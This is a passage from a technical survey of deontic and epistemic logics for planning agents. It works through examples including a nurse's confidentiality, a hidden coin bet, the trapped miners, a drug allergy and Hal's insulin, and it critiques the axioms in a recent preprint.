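| At the start | All four | All four |
| After the first message | G reduced, H reduced | G normal, H reduced |
| After the second message | H reduced | (no second message) |

Both plans reach the goal, but the planner accepts only the second. It rejects the first because the nurse ends up knowing that the patient has H, whichever of the two messages is sent first.

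The nurse forgets nothing and the diagnosis does not change, so messages can only rule out worlds the nurse considers possible. No later message can undo a breach of confidentiality, and the planner can abandon a plan as soon as one occurs. But a later message can still fulfil a duty to inform. In an example from Aucher and colleagues, anyone who receives a list of websites must also know that some of them carry spyware. The Sender may not send the list alone, but it may send the list and the warning in one message. Aucher and colleagues leave open whether it may send the list first and the warning second. This question does not arise in the nurse's plan, which requires confidentiality at every step and knowledge of the dose only at the end.

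Both halves of the rule matter. Suppose it contained only ¬K_n H, and the nurse, who knows the rule, asks for the kidney result after hearing the dose. If the patient had G, the assistant could answer, because the rule would not stop her from learning that the patient does not have H. If the patient had H, the assistant would have to refuse, and the refusal would reveal the diagnosis. Under the full rule it refuses in both cases, so she learns nothing from the refusal. Aucher and colleagues describe the same leak with a secret agent, whose reply "I cannot tell this to you" reveals that he is one if the answer for anyone else would have been "no". They can add a rule that the Recipient may not know about the prohibition, but only the extension in their appendix can derive that learning of the prohibition reveals the secret.

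The rule also has some serious limits:

- A patient with H and normal kidneys needs 20 mg, and that dose alone reveals the diagnosis. No truthful plan reaches the goal, so someone has to decide whether treatment or confidentiality comes first.
- If G is very rare, a dose of 10 mg leaves the nurse almost certain that the patient has H. The rule still counts this as not knowing.
- If she has already seen the kidney result on a chart, the "safe" plan reveals the diagnosis. An assistant that is unsure what she has seen should check its plan against every possibility it cannot rule out.
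- A lie could satisfy the rule. After giving the dose, the assistant could say that the kidneys are normal, and she would wrongly conclude that the patient has G. A false belief is not knowledge, so truthfulness needs a rule of its own.

### Steps towards an ideal state, and what happens after a leak

Li, Gabbay and Markovich (2022), in *Dynamic Deontic Logic for Permitted Announcements*, permit an announcement if it would not lead to forbidden knowledge. Li, Aucher and colleagues (2025), in *From Knowledge to Action*, refine this idea. They start from the receiver's ideal states of knowledge, which are those that comply with the policy, and define:

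- An announcement is strongly permitted if it puts the receiver in an ideal state.
- An announcement is weakly permitted if some ideal state in which the receiver knows its content is still within reach.
- An announcement is obligatory if it is true and the receiver knows its content in every ideal state still within reach.

One example is an airline that needs a passenger's name and either her phone number or her email address. Giving her name is obligatory and weakly permitted, but not strongly permitted, because the airline needs more than her name. Giving her name and phone number is strongly permitted.

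The nurse is in an ideal state when she knows the dose and does not know the diagnosis. Telling her that the dose is 10 mg is strongly permitted, while telling her that it is at most 10 mg is only weakly permitted. Telling her the kidney result is not weakly permitted. The result reveals nothing forbidden by itself, but once she has it she cannot learn the dose without learning the diagnosis. A planner that tests for weak permission can therefore reject the first plan one step earlier than a planner that applies the confidentiality rule.

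Suppose that the diagnosis has leaked to the nurse before she has heard the dose. She will not forget it, so no ideal state can be reached. As Li and colleagues point out, every true announcement then counts as obligatory under their definition. An assistant that followed it literally would respond to the leak by reading out the rest of the patient's file. The definition that Aucher and colleagues use is instead too strict. It permits a message only if the resulting situation complies with the whole policy, so the assistant may not even tell her the dose until someone removes the broken rule from the policy. A planner could avoid both results by checking only whether a message would cause a new breach.

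## Betting on a hidden coin

The assistant that advised the nurse had the patient's whole file, and only the nurse was missing facts. Often, though, the agent that has to act is missing a fact that the best action may depend on. Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") suits such cases because it represents an agent's options at a moment and the futures each option leaves open.

### One choice before a coin toss

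Suppose a dealer is about to toss a coin. A bettor can bet on heads, bet on tails, or refrain. She ends up with €10 if she bets correctly, nothing if she bets wrongly, and €5 if she refrains.

She makes her choice at a moment m. A history is one complete course that time could take. Six histories run through m, because each of her three options can go with heads or with tails. Stit logic treats an action as the set of histories that it leaves open, so her three actions divide the six histories into three pairs. She can choose a pair, but not a history within it. Formulas are true or false at a moment-history pair, written m/h:

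- [a]p, "a sees to it that p", is true at m/h if and only if p is true on every history in the same action as h.
- □p, "p is settled", is true at m/h if and only if p is true on every history through m. ◇p requires only one such history.

If she bets on heads and the coin lands heads, she wins. She sees to it that she gambles, but not that she wins, because the same action also contains a history in which she loses.

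Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, defined what an agent ought to do by comparing its actions. Each history has a value, which here is the bettor's money. One action is at least as good as another if every history in the first is worth at least as much as every history in the second. The first action dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second, but the second is not at least as good as the first. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it, and O[a]p, "a ought to see to it that p", is true if and only if p is true on every history in every optimal action.

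Each bet leads to €0 or €10 and refraining leads to €5, so no action dominates another. All three actions are therefore optimal, and the bettor has no obligation either to gamble or to refrain. But she bets and wins in the best histories, so a rule based only on those histories would oblige her to gamble. Horty argues that his analysis is better than the simpler view that an agent has a duty to do something whenever it ought to be the case that she does it.

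### The same bet with the coin already down

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss three puzzles from Horty in which the dealer first places the coin on the table and hides it. The bettor now chooses at one of two moments, one with heads up and one with tails up, and she cannot tell which. Only the payoff for refraining differs between the puzzles:

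| | Correct bet | Wrong bet | Refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | €10 | €0 | €5 |
| Second puzzle | €10 | €0 | €10 |
| Third puzzle | €10 | €0 | €0 |

An obvious way to take her ignorance into account is to put K_a in front of the ought. K_a O[a]p then means that she knows she ought to see to it that p. This goes wrong in each puzzle:

- In the first, betting on heads is the only optimal action if heads is up, and betting on tails is the only optimal action if tails is up. Both are gambles, so K_a O[a](gamble) is true. She knows that she ought to gamble, although she may lose everything and could have had €5 for certain.
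- In the second, she can have €10 for certain, so she ought to refrain. But if heads is up, betting on heads also brings €10 and is also optimal. O[a](not gamble) is therefore false at both moments, and she cannot know that she ought to refrain.
- In the third, only a winning bet is optimal at either moment, so K_a O[a](win) is true. But this knowledge does not help her decide which bet to place.

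The formula selects the best action separately at each moment and then identifies what these actions have in common. In the first puzzle they all involve gambling, but the bettor cannot place whichever bet is right. Horty's rule gave her no duty to gamble before the toss, and she knows no more about the coin now. The definition of knowledge-based obligation in Uma's case also puts K in front of a judgement about what is best in each history, so it too gives the bettor no duty to refrain in the second puzzle.

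The third puzzle also raises a question about the principle that "ought" implies "can". *Doing Without Action Types* distinguishes causal ability from epistemic ability, which requires knowledge. The bettor has the causal ability to win, since ◇[a](win) is true at both moments. She lacks the epistemic ability because no available action would let her knowingly win.

### Choosing the same kind of action in every world

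In basic stit logic, betting on heads when the coin is heads up and betting on heads when it is tails up are unrelated sets of histories. Horty and Pacuit added action types in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017), so that both bets belong to the same type, "bet on heads". Actions of the same type can have different results at different moments. The bettor can choose the type but not the moment, so she knowingly sees to it that p only if her type of action guarantees p at every moment she cannot rule out.

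Horty then used action types to define what an agent ought to do given its knowledge. One type is at least as good as another if it does at least as well at each moment the agent cannot rule out. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the payoff if heads is up, and the second is the payoff if tails is up:

| | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Refrain | Optimal types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 | All three |
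| Second puzzle | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Refrain |
| Third puzzle | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | Both bets |

So she has no duty to gamble in the first puzzle, a duty to refrain in the second, and no duty to win in the third, because either bet might lose. Horty's original rule gives the same results if the dealer has not yet tossed the coin.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object to two of its requirements. The first is that an agent's uncertainty must be between whole moments, so K_a cannot express that the bettor knows which action she is performing. The second is that moments she cannot tell apart must offer the same types of action, which would take infinitely many axioms to express. It is an open problem whether finitely many axioms would be enough if the formal language could name the types.

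Their own solution uses no types. They let ignorance connect moment-history pairs instead of moments. The bettor cannot distinguish betting on heads with heads up from betting on heads with tails up, but she can distinguish both from refraining. This relation already links the actions that Horty would group under one type. For an action L and any moment that the agent cannot rule out, the histories there that she cannot tell apart from those in L form L's "epistemic cluster" at that moment. The logic then has two oughts:

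- The objective ought, O[a]p, is Horty's original one.
- The subjective ought, O_s[a]p, compares actions by their clusters at every moment the agent cannot rule out. It is true if and only if p is true throughout the clusters of every action that is optimal in this comparison.

K_a O[a](gamble) is still true in the first puzzle, but it now means only that one of the bets would beat refraining, whichever way up the coin is. It no longer implies that she should gamble, since O_s[a](gamble) is false. The results for the subjective ought match the table. In the third puzzle the authors list all three actions as subjectively optimal, but by their definition refraining is not, because a bet can win something and cannot lose anything. The bettor therefore has a subjective duty to gamble, though not to win, and the authors' solution to the puzzle still holds.

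Comparing actions across worlds also helps with Uma's unanswered doorbell. Suppose she will treat Sam if Ann tells her he is ill, and will otherwise do nothing. Opening the door leads to a value of 1 if Sam is ill and 2 if he is well, while ignoring the bell leads to 0 if he is ill and 2 if he is well. Opening is never worse and may be better, so she subjectively ought to open the door. But if getting up lowers the value even slightly when Sam is well, neither action dominates the other and she no longer has this duty. The delivery robot's sensing action lowers the value in a similar way.

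Ramírez Abarca and Broersen place two conditions on knowledge, each with its own axiom:

- K_a p → [a]p. An agent can know only what its own action guarantees. The bettor therefore cannot know what another agent is choosing at the same moment.
- ◇K_a p → K_a ◇p. If an agent can knowingly bring something about, it knows that this result is possible. Moments that it cannot tell apart therefore have to offer similar actions.

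Two further laws concern the subjective ought. The first, O_s[a]p → ◇K_a p, limits subjective duties to what the agent can knowingly do, so the bettor has no subjective duty to win in the third puzzle. The second, O_s[a]p → K_a □O_s[a]p, means that an agent always knows its subjective duties. Neither the subjective nor the objective ought implies the other. In the second puzzle the bettor's duty to refrain is subjective but not objective, and in the third her duty to win is objective but not subjective.

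The authors prove that their axioms are sound and complete, which means that the provable formulas are exactly those true throughout a certain class of models. These models can give a history one value for objective oughts and another for subjective oughts. They concede that using two values has no philosophical basis and describe it as a technical device for the proof. Their solution to the puzzles needs only one set of values, and so does the completeness proof if the language contains only the subjective ought.

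### Probabilities and a mistaken chart

Dominance does not depend on how likely the outcomes are. If the bettor in the first puzzle were 99% sure that heads was up, all three actions would still be optimal. The same is true if refraining pays €9.99 instead of €5. The trapped miners puzzle has the same structure as this last case.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilities. An agent believes p if p has probability 1 given its information, and believes p conditional on q if p has probability 1 once q is added to that information. The authors take conditional probability as basic, so that an agent can learn something to which it had given probability 0. An action's expected value is then

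EU(L) = the sum of Pr(h | a's information when performing L) × Value(h) over the histories h in L's clusters.

The third ought, O_b[a]p, is true if and only if p is true throughout the clusters of every action with the highest expected value. With a fair coin, every action in the first puzzle has an expected value of €5, so she has no duty to choose any particular one. If heads has a probability of 60%, betting on heads has an expected value of €6, so she ought to do it.

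Their main example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless his stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. He ate an hour before admission, but his chart has the wrong figure. The anaesthetist gives the drug and he dies. In the model, the probabilities and values are:

| | Probability | Give the anaesthetic | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
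| Empty stomach | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Recent meal | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |

Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. She has no subjective duty either way, since neither action dominates the other. But giving it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it, so given her beliefs she ought to give it. The authors suggest this is a good reason to excuse her.

The excuse depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. In this table, the patient's death is only as bad as his being ready for surgery is good. If death had a value below −9, the anaesthetist ought to withhold the drug, even with the same chart and beliefs. Unlike dominance, which uses only the order of the outcomes, expected value requires someone to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

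The belief-based ought can even conflict with the subjective one. In a variation on the example, giving the anaesthetic has a value of 2 on an empty stomach and 0 after a meal, while withholding it has values of 1 and 0. Giving it dominates, so she subjectively ought to give it. But the formula for expected value uses her probabilities given each action. If an empty stomach has a probability of 0.1 given that she gives the drug and 0.9 given that she withholds it, the expected values are 0.2 and 0.9, so she ought to withhold it in the belief-based sense. This is strange, because nothing she does now can change whether the patient has eaten. A designer can avoid such conflicts by requiring the agent's probabilities for facts that are already settled to be the same for every action.

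The 2021 logic also has axioms that are sound and complete for models that can use a different set of values for each of the three oughts. It is decidable, because every satisfiable formula is true in some finite model.

### Degrees of guilty mind

Criminal law has long distinguished what people do from what they know they are doing. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009, published in a journal in 2011) uses an epistemic stit logic to describe degrees of guilty mind. American law recognises acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, as well as strict liability, where the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

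Broersen gives the example of a train passenger who unknowingly has a dangerous contagious disease, sits next to someone and infects them. He argues that the passenger did not spread the disease voluntarily, because he did not know what he was doing. Voluntary action also requires that the agent could have done otherwise. A man who is thrown from a building and kills someone by landing on them had no alternative, even if he knew what would happen.

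Broersen's actions take effect at the next moment instead of immediately, partly because standard stit logics for groups of agents are undecidable. He adds a constant V, which means that a violation has occurred, and defines a duty to see to it that p by the condition under which failing causes a violation:

□(condition → [a]V)

Let p be "the neighbour is not infected", and suppose that only the passenger could infect the neighbour. The four main conditions are:

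- Strict liability: ¬[a]p. He does not ensure that the neighbour stays uninfected.
- Recklessness: ¬K_a[a]p. He does not knowingly ensure it.
- An intermediate degree: K_a ¬[a]p. He knows that he is not ensuring it.
- Acting knowingly: K_a[a]¬p. He knowingly infects the neighbour.

Applied to four passengers who all sit down next to someone, these conditions give the following violations:

| Passenger | Strict liability | Recklessness | Intermediate | Knowingly |
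|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, but cannot rule out being ill | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ill and certain to infect, but does not know he is ill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Knows he is ill and might infect the neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows he is ill and is certain to infect the neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first passenger harms nobody and breaks only the recklessness rule. Broersen says strict liability has the greatest "deontic strength", since it doesn't accept a person's state of mind as an excuse. But in his formulas the recklessness rule is more demanding, because a duty to do something knowingly implies a duty to do it. He welcomes this implication, unlike the one in Åqvist's paradox, since someone who ought to knowingly protect his neighbour certainly ought to protect him.

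The recklessness rule also treats a passenger who suspects he is ill the same as one who has never thought about it, because neither knows that sitting down is safe. In law, a person is usually reckless only if he is aware of the risk. The logic cannot represent a person who is unaware of a risk, because S5 rules out unnoticed ignorance.

All four rules apply even to someone who has never heard of them, as in the legal principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Broersen also defines versions with K_a[a]V in place of [a]V, in which a violator knows he is committing a violation. He groups negligence with strict liability because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not on what the agent knew. His logic cannot express acting purposely because it does not represent goals. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds intention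 to knowledge, belief and obligation to describe several kinds of responsibility.

### Plans that an agent cannot tell apart

Broersen's operators cover a single step, but complying with a rule often takes a whole plan. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying*, consider what it takes to follow one knowingly. Their example is a building's fire procedure, which tells people to sound the alarm, leave by the stairs or a ramp, and call the fire brigade. They compare three plans:

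- Stairs: pull the alarm, take the stairs, call the fire brigade.
- Ramp: pull the alarm, take the ramp, call the fire brigade.
- Lift: pull the alarm, take the lift, call the fire brigade.

The model is a graph of states connected by actions, together with a set of "normative" plans that the rules support. This set contains the stairs plan and the ramp plan, but not the lift plan. It must also contain at least one plan that an agent can carry out from any state, which here is to keep calm. For each agent, the model groups the plans that the agent cannot tell apart. Agent i has taken a safety course, so i's groups are {stairs, ramp} and {lift}. Agent j has not, and treats all ways out as equally good, so j has one group, {stairs, ramp, lift}.

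Kc_i(q, p), "agent i knowingly complies with p given q", is true if and only if i has a group of plans that meets three conditions:

1. Every plan in the group is normative.
2. From every state where q is true, i can carry out every plan in the group to the end, whatever happens along the way.
3. Every plan in the group, if started in a state where q is true, ends only in states where p is true.

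(Each agent also has an empty group, which stands for a plan that always fails. A program has to treat this group as impossible to carry out, as the completeness proof does. Otherwise it would meet all three conditions trivially and make every Kc formula true.)

Let q be "there is a fire and the agent is able to evacuate", and let p be "the agent is safe". Then Kc_i(q, p) is true because of the group {stairs, ramp}. Kc_j(q, p) is false because j's only group includes the lift plan, which is not normative and can leave j trapped and unable to call anyone. Kc_j(q, p) would be false even if the lift were perfectly reliable, since the first condition would still fail. Agent j may take the stairs, as i does, but j would be following the procedure by luck.

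The definition concerns what agents are in a position to do, so Kc_i(q, p) remains true even if i panics and takes the lift. A planner can apply the same test to the plan it is about to carry out by checking whether every plan it cannot tell apart from that one also complies.

The groups represent ignorance about plans, and the logic has no separate operator for knowledge of facts. In the third puzzle, for example, suppose that the bettor can tell her three options apart and that all of them are normative. She knowingly complies with winning given that heads is up, because betting on heads wins in every state where heads is up, but not given only that the coin is on the table. No formula can express whether she knows that heads is up, so a designer who uses Kc to guide an agent has to choose conditions that the agent can recognise.

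This narrow focus keeps the computational complexity of reasoning relatively low. Areces and colleagues give a sound and complete set of axioms and show that model checking is in P. Satisfiability is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic, because every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length. They also add an operator for what agents can do regardless of the rules. The extended logic has complete axioms too, but its exact complexity is still open.

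The model-checking result assumes that someone has already supplied the model, including the normative plans and each agent's groups. If a building has 20 junctions in a row with two ways to go at each, a list of its routes has more than a million entries.

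## The trapped miners and obligations from expected value

Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, took this case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to a 1980 book by Donald Regan.

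The number of survivors depends on the choice and on where the miners are:

| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the last column, the two locations are equally likely, so blocking A has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Blocking A would have a higher expected value than blocking neither only if the probability that the miners are in A were above 90%. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that under most reasonable moral theories, including those that do not maximise expected value, the rescuers should block neither. Dominance is too weak to give this answer, as it was for the bettor who could have €9.99 for certain. The subjective ought of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore permits any of the three options.

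### Reasoning by cases

While deliberating, the rescuers would also find it natural to reason as follows:

1. The miners are in A or they are in B.
2. If they are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

Line 4 conflicts with the conclusion that they ought to block neither. The derivation uses only the ordinary rules for "or" and modus ponens, which lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q". A program that applied its moral rules this way would conclude that it has to block a shaft.

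One reply is that lines 2 and 3 are about the objective ought and "block neither" is about the subjective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that advice would then make no sense. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." She seems to disagree with them, but she doesn't if she and the rescuers mean different things by "ought". Two oughts are also not enough. Another adviser might not know where the miners are but know that the water will behave unexpectedly, so that the way to guarantee nine survivors is to block A. Her advice depends neither on all the facts nor on what the rescuers know. This is less of a problem in a formal language than in English, because a formal language can label each ought with the information it depends on.

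Another reply is to read line 2 as "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A", and line 3 similarly. Line 4 then no longer follows directly. But suppose the ideal worlds are among those the rescuers cannot rule out. In each of them the miners are in one of the shafts and the rescuers block that shaft, so the rescuers still ought to block one shaft. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the difficulty to the ranking of worlds. The best worlds compatible with the rescuers' information are plausibly those where they happen to block the right shaft. Any definition based only on these worlds therefore implies that the rescuers ought to gamble, including the operator that Grossi and colleagues used for Uma.

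Kolodny and MacFarlane instead let the ranking of worlds depend on the information. Given what the rescuers know now, a world where both shafts stay open can be better than one where A is blocked. Given what they would know if they found the miners in A, it can be worse. The word "if" adds its condition to the information, so lines 2 and 3 are true. Line 4 does not follow, because the miners can be in A without the rescuers knowing it. Kolodny and MacFarlane therefore give up modus ponens as a universally valid rule. They also give a parallel nonmoral case. If the butler did it, the murder must have happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, it must have happened in the evening. A detective who knows only that one of them did it cannot conclude that either it must have happened in the morning or it must have happened in the evening. Other philosophers have proposed solutions that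 keep modus ponens.

*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) criticises deontic logicians for trying to capture "ought" with a single operator, separate from belief, action, causation and desire. It includes the principle that if you ought to do something given C, and also given not-C, you ought to do it without checking whether C is true. With expected values, this principle holds if the action is the same in both cases and choosing it does not affect C. It fails for "block the shaft with the miners in it", which describes a different action in each case.

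### Action models and the product update

Since the right choice depends on information, a formal treatment has to represent how information changes. Dynamic epistemic logic does this with action models, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. Suppose a listener puts her ear to a pipe and learns which shaft the miners are in while her partner watches. He can tell that she has found out, but not what she heard.

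Before this happens there are two worlds, a (miners in A) and b (miners in B), and neither rescuer can tell them apart. The action model has two events:

- e: the listener hears the miners in A. The precondition, pre(e), is that they are there.
- f: the listener hears the miners in B. The precondition, pre(f), is that they are there.

The action model also has an accessibility relation for each agent, just as a model of knowledge does, but it links events instead of worlds. The listener can tell e from f, and her partner cannot. The product update combines the two models:

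1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. This gives (a, e) and (b, f).
2. Link two pairs for an agent if and only if the agent could not tell the worlds apart before and cannot tell the events apart.
3. Keep the facts of each world as they were.

The listener now has no link between (a, e) and (b, f), so she knows where the miners are. Her partner still has that link, so he doesn't know where they are, but he knows that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls this a semi-private announcement. Other action models represent private messages and misleading messages.

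Two operators describe the result of an event. [e]p means that if e can happen, p is true afterwards. ⟨e⟩p means that e can happen and p is true afterwards. The first is therefore trivially true wherever e is impossible. (A planner can use action models as its actions, although deciding whether a plan exists is then undecidable in general.)

### Obligations to perform the best action

Cignarale's preprint of May 2026 adds values to this machinery. In his Deontic Action Model Logic, a function f gives each world a natural number, its desirability. All agents share these numbers, and an update does not change them. Each decision point is an action model containing at least two actions that one agent can choose between. The expected value of action α for agent i is the average desirability of the worlds that i cannot rule out and where α is possible:

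E_i(α) = (1/n) × the sum of f(w) over those n worlds.

The formula O_i(α | φ) reads "i ought to do α under the condition φ". It is true at a world if and only if:

1. α is possible there and φ is true after α, which is ⟨α⟩φ.
2. E_i(α) is at least as high as the expected value of every other action at the decision point.

Because updates leave desirability alone, blocking a shaft cannot save anybody in this logic. The outcomes have to be in the worlds already. The initial model therefore has six worlds, one for each combination of a location (A or B) and a number of survivors (10, 9 or 0), and each action selects the worlds that fit it:

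| Action | Worlds where it is possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | A with 10 survivors, B with 0 | 5 |
| Block B | A with 0 survivors, B with 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | A with 9 survivors, B with 9 | 9 |

Cignarale concludes that the agent ought to block neither. The values support this, but under the definition of O_i the obligation holds only at the two worlds where the agent complies with it, because each of the six worlds allows only one action. At the world with the miners in A and ten survivors, for example, blocking neither is impossible, so condition 1 fails and there is no obligation to do it. Cignarale says that his preconditions also represent what an action reveals, and that the worlds are part of a simulation. In that case, condition 1 should require only that ⟨α⟩φ be true at some world the agent cannot rule out. With that change, the obligation holds at all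 six worlds.

A more natural model would have two worlds, one for each location, and let the action change the number of survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes action models that can change facts. To use them here, a modeller would have to compute desirability from the facts that hold after the action.

The condition φ has to be true after the action, but it doesn't narrow the set of worlds used in the average. "If the miners are in A, block A" becomes O_i(block A | A), which is false everywhere, because blocking A still has an expected value of 5. The logic therefore gets "block neither" right but not lines 2 and 3. It can recover something close to them with an update. If someone first announces that the miners are in A, only three worlds remain and blocking A has a value of 10.

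### Telling a colleague about an allergy

Cignarale's other example resembles the case of Uma and Nurse Rebecca. Alice is about to treat a patient who is allergic to drug d. Bethany knows about the allergy, Alice does not, and Alice wrongly thinks that Bethany doesn't either. Drug d works almost every time in patients without the allergy and never in patients with it. Drug d′ works 40% of the time in both groups. These success rates serve as desirabilities, and the expected values for Alice are:

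| | Give d | Give d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Bethany says nothing | 50 | 40 |
| Bethany tells her | 0 | 40 |

Alice therefore ought to give d if she hears nothing and d′ if Bethany tells her about the allergy. Cignarale expresses Bethany's duty with the formula O_b(tell | O_a(give d′ | K_a allergy)), which is true. The formula is false if "say nothing" replaces "tell".

But Bethany's own expected values do not favour telling. She considers two worlds possible, one where the patient gets d (value 0) and one where he gets d′ (value 40). The average is 20 whether or not she speaks. The two formulas differ only because K_a allergy is true after Bethany tells Alice and false if she says nothing. By the same definition, O_b(say nothing | ¬K_a allergy) is also true, and without any condition, Bethany ought to tell Alice and also ought to say nothing. Cignarale accepts that ties can produce conflicting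 obligations, but here the tie leaves Bethany with no reason to speak.

A prediction of what Alice will do is missing. If Bethany expects Alice to do what she ought to, given her information, then telling her is worth 40 and silence is worth 0. Pacuit and colleagues made that kind of assumption explicit when they derived Ann's duty to tell Uma.

### Equal likelihood and a faulty axiom

Alice's 50 also depends on giving every world the same weight, which makes an allergy as likely as its absence. If d′ worked 60% of the time, an uninformed Alice would be obliged to give it under this logic, even if only one patient in a thousand had the allergy and d would cure almost everyone.

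The weights also depend on how finely the modeller divides the worlds. Suppose the model distinguishes ten galleries in shaft A but treats shaft B as a single location. Blocking A now saves ten miners in ten worlds and none in the eleventh, an average of about 9.1, so the rescuers ought to block A, even though neither the mine nor the evidence has changed. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen already include them in their stit logic, where dividing a world in two need not change its total probability.

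Cignarale's agents also act one at a time, so the logic doesn't cover two crews who must each decide at the same moment whether to block a shaft.

The axioms have a different problem. To prove the system complete, Cignarale gives rules for rewriting every formula with O_i as one without it. The rule for knowledge, R4, is:

O_i(α | K_i φ) ↔ K_i O_i(α | φ)

A model with two worlds is enough to refute it. Let p be true at w1 and false at w2, let agent i be unable to tell them apart, and let their desirabilities be 1 and 0. Action α is possible only where p is true, while action β is possible in both worlds. Then E_i(α) = 1 and E_i(β) = 1/2, so α is the better action. At w1:

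- O_i(α | K_i p) is true. α is possible, it leaves only w1, and i therefore knows p afterwards.
- K_i O_i(α | p) is false. It requires O_i(α | p) to be true at w2 as well, where α is impossible.

The proof goes wrong by replacing a box with a diamond. The standard axiom for knowledge after an action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, uses the box form, so worlds where the action is impossible do no harm. R4 can be repaired in the same way:

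O_i(α | K_i φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ K_i(pre(α) → O_i(α | φ))

This assumes that α's place in the ranking is the same at every world i cannot rule out where α is possible.

The rule for negation fails too. It makes O_i(α | ¬φ) equivalent to pre(α) ∧ ¬O_i(α | φ). If α is possible but not the best action, both obligations are false, so the left side is false and the right side is true. Adding "α is best" to the right side fixes this. Until someone makes these repairs and rechecks the proofs, the paper's soundness and completeness theorems are not established. The calculations for the miners do not depend on these theorems.

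### Planning when moral theories disagree

Expected value requires a single number for each outcome. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, for example, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give this example as a reason to doubt that one number is enough. Their planner works over many steps, with probabilities, and can apply several moral theories at once. They call the formal problem a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process. It consists of:

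- states, actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an initial state and a horizon H, which is the number of steps;
- moral considerations, which extract what matters from each step and combine it with probabilities (one might add up expected utility, another record whether there is any chance of breaking the law);
- moral theories, which use the considerations to compare plans;
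- a ranking of the theories, in which ties are possible.

A solution is a policy, which specifies an action for each state and time step. A fixed sequence of actions would not be enough, because the agent cannot predict which states it will reach.

The running example is a dilemma from a 1992 book by Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal doesn't have permission to take it. In the simple version, a new supply arrives in two hours. Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each hour he waits, so he survives the wait with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

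To compare policies, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. It judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. The program creates an argument for each policy from each history that the policy could produce, of the form "it was right to choose this policy, which led to this history". Under a given theory, another policy's argument attacks this one if two things are true:

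1. The other policy's history turned out better.
2. The other policy was already expected to be better at the start.

The second condition excludes mere bad luck. A higher-ranked theory blocks the attack if it prefers the policy under attack. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability of ending in an outcome under attack, counted once for each theory that attacks it, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest total. (The formula printed in the paper counts every attacking argument instead, so the total also depends on how finely the modeller divides the other policies' outcomes.)

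When utilitarianism is the only theory applied to the miners case, blocking A has a non-acceptability of 0.5. If the rescuers block A and the miners are in B, nobody survives, and blocking neither had a higher expected value and would have had a better outcome. Blocking B also has a non-acceptability of 0.5, by the same reasoning. Blocking neither has 0, since no other choice had a higher expected value. With utilitarianism alone, the policies with a non-acceptability of 0 are exactly those with the highest expected utility, so the method gives new results only when a second theory is involved.

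For Hal, suppose that utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing have the same rank, and that each death counts as −10. The figures work out as follows:

| Policy | Attacked by utilitarianism | Attacked by the rule | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait both hours | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

So Hal waits, although waiting kills him with probability 0.84. If he stole the insulin, he and Carla would each die with probability 0.25. The measure accounts for the probability of an objection under each theory, but not its seriousness. Hal would still wait even if the wait were longer, because his probability of dying would stay below 1, while the theft would be certain. Ranking utilitarianism above the rule blocks the rule's attacks, and Hal then steals.

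### The insulin experiments

The experiments use a longer version with 20 ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6 and Carla with probability 0.1. Hal may be arrested on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money behind. The theories are based on Hal's interests, Carla's interests, a ban on stealing, or a ban on stealing without compensation.

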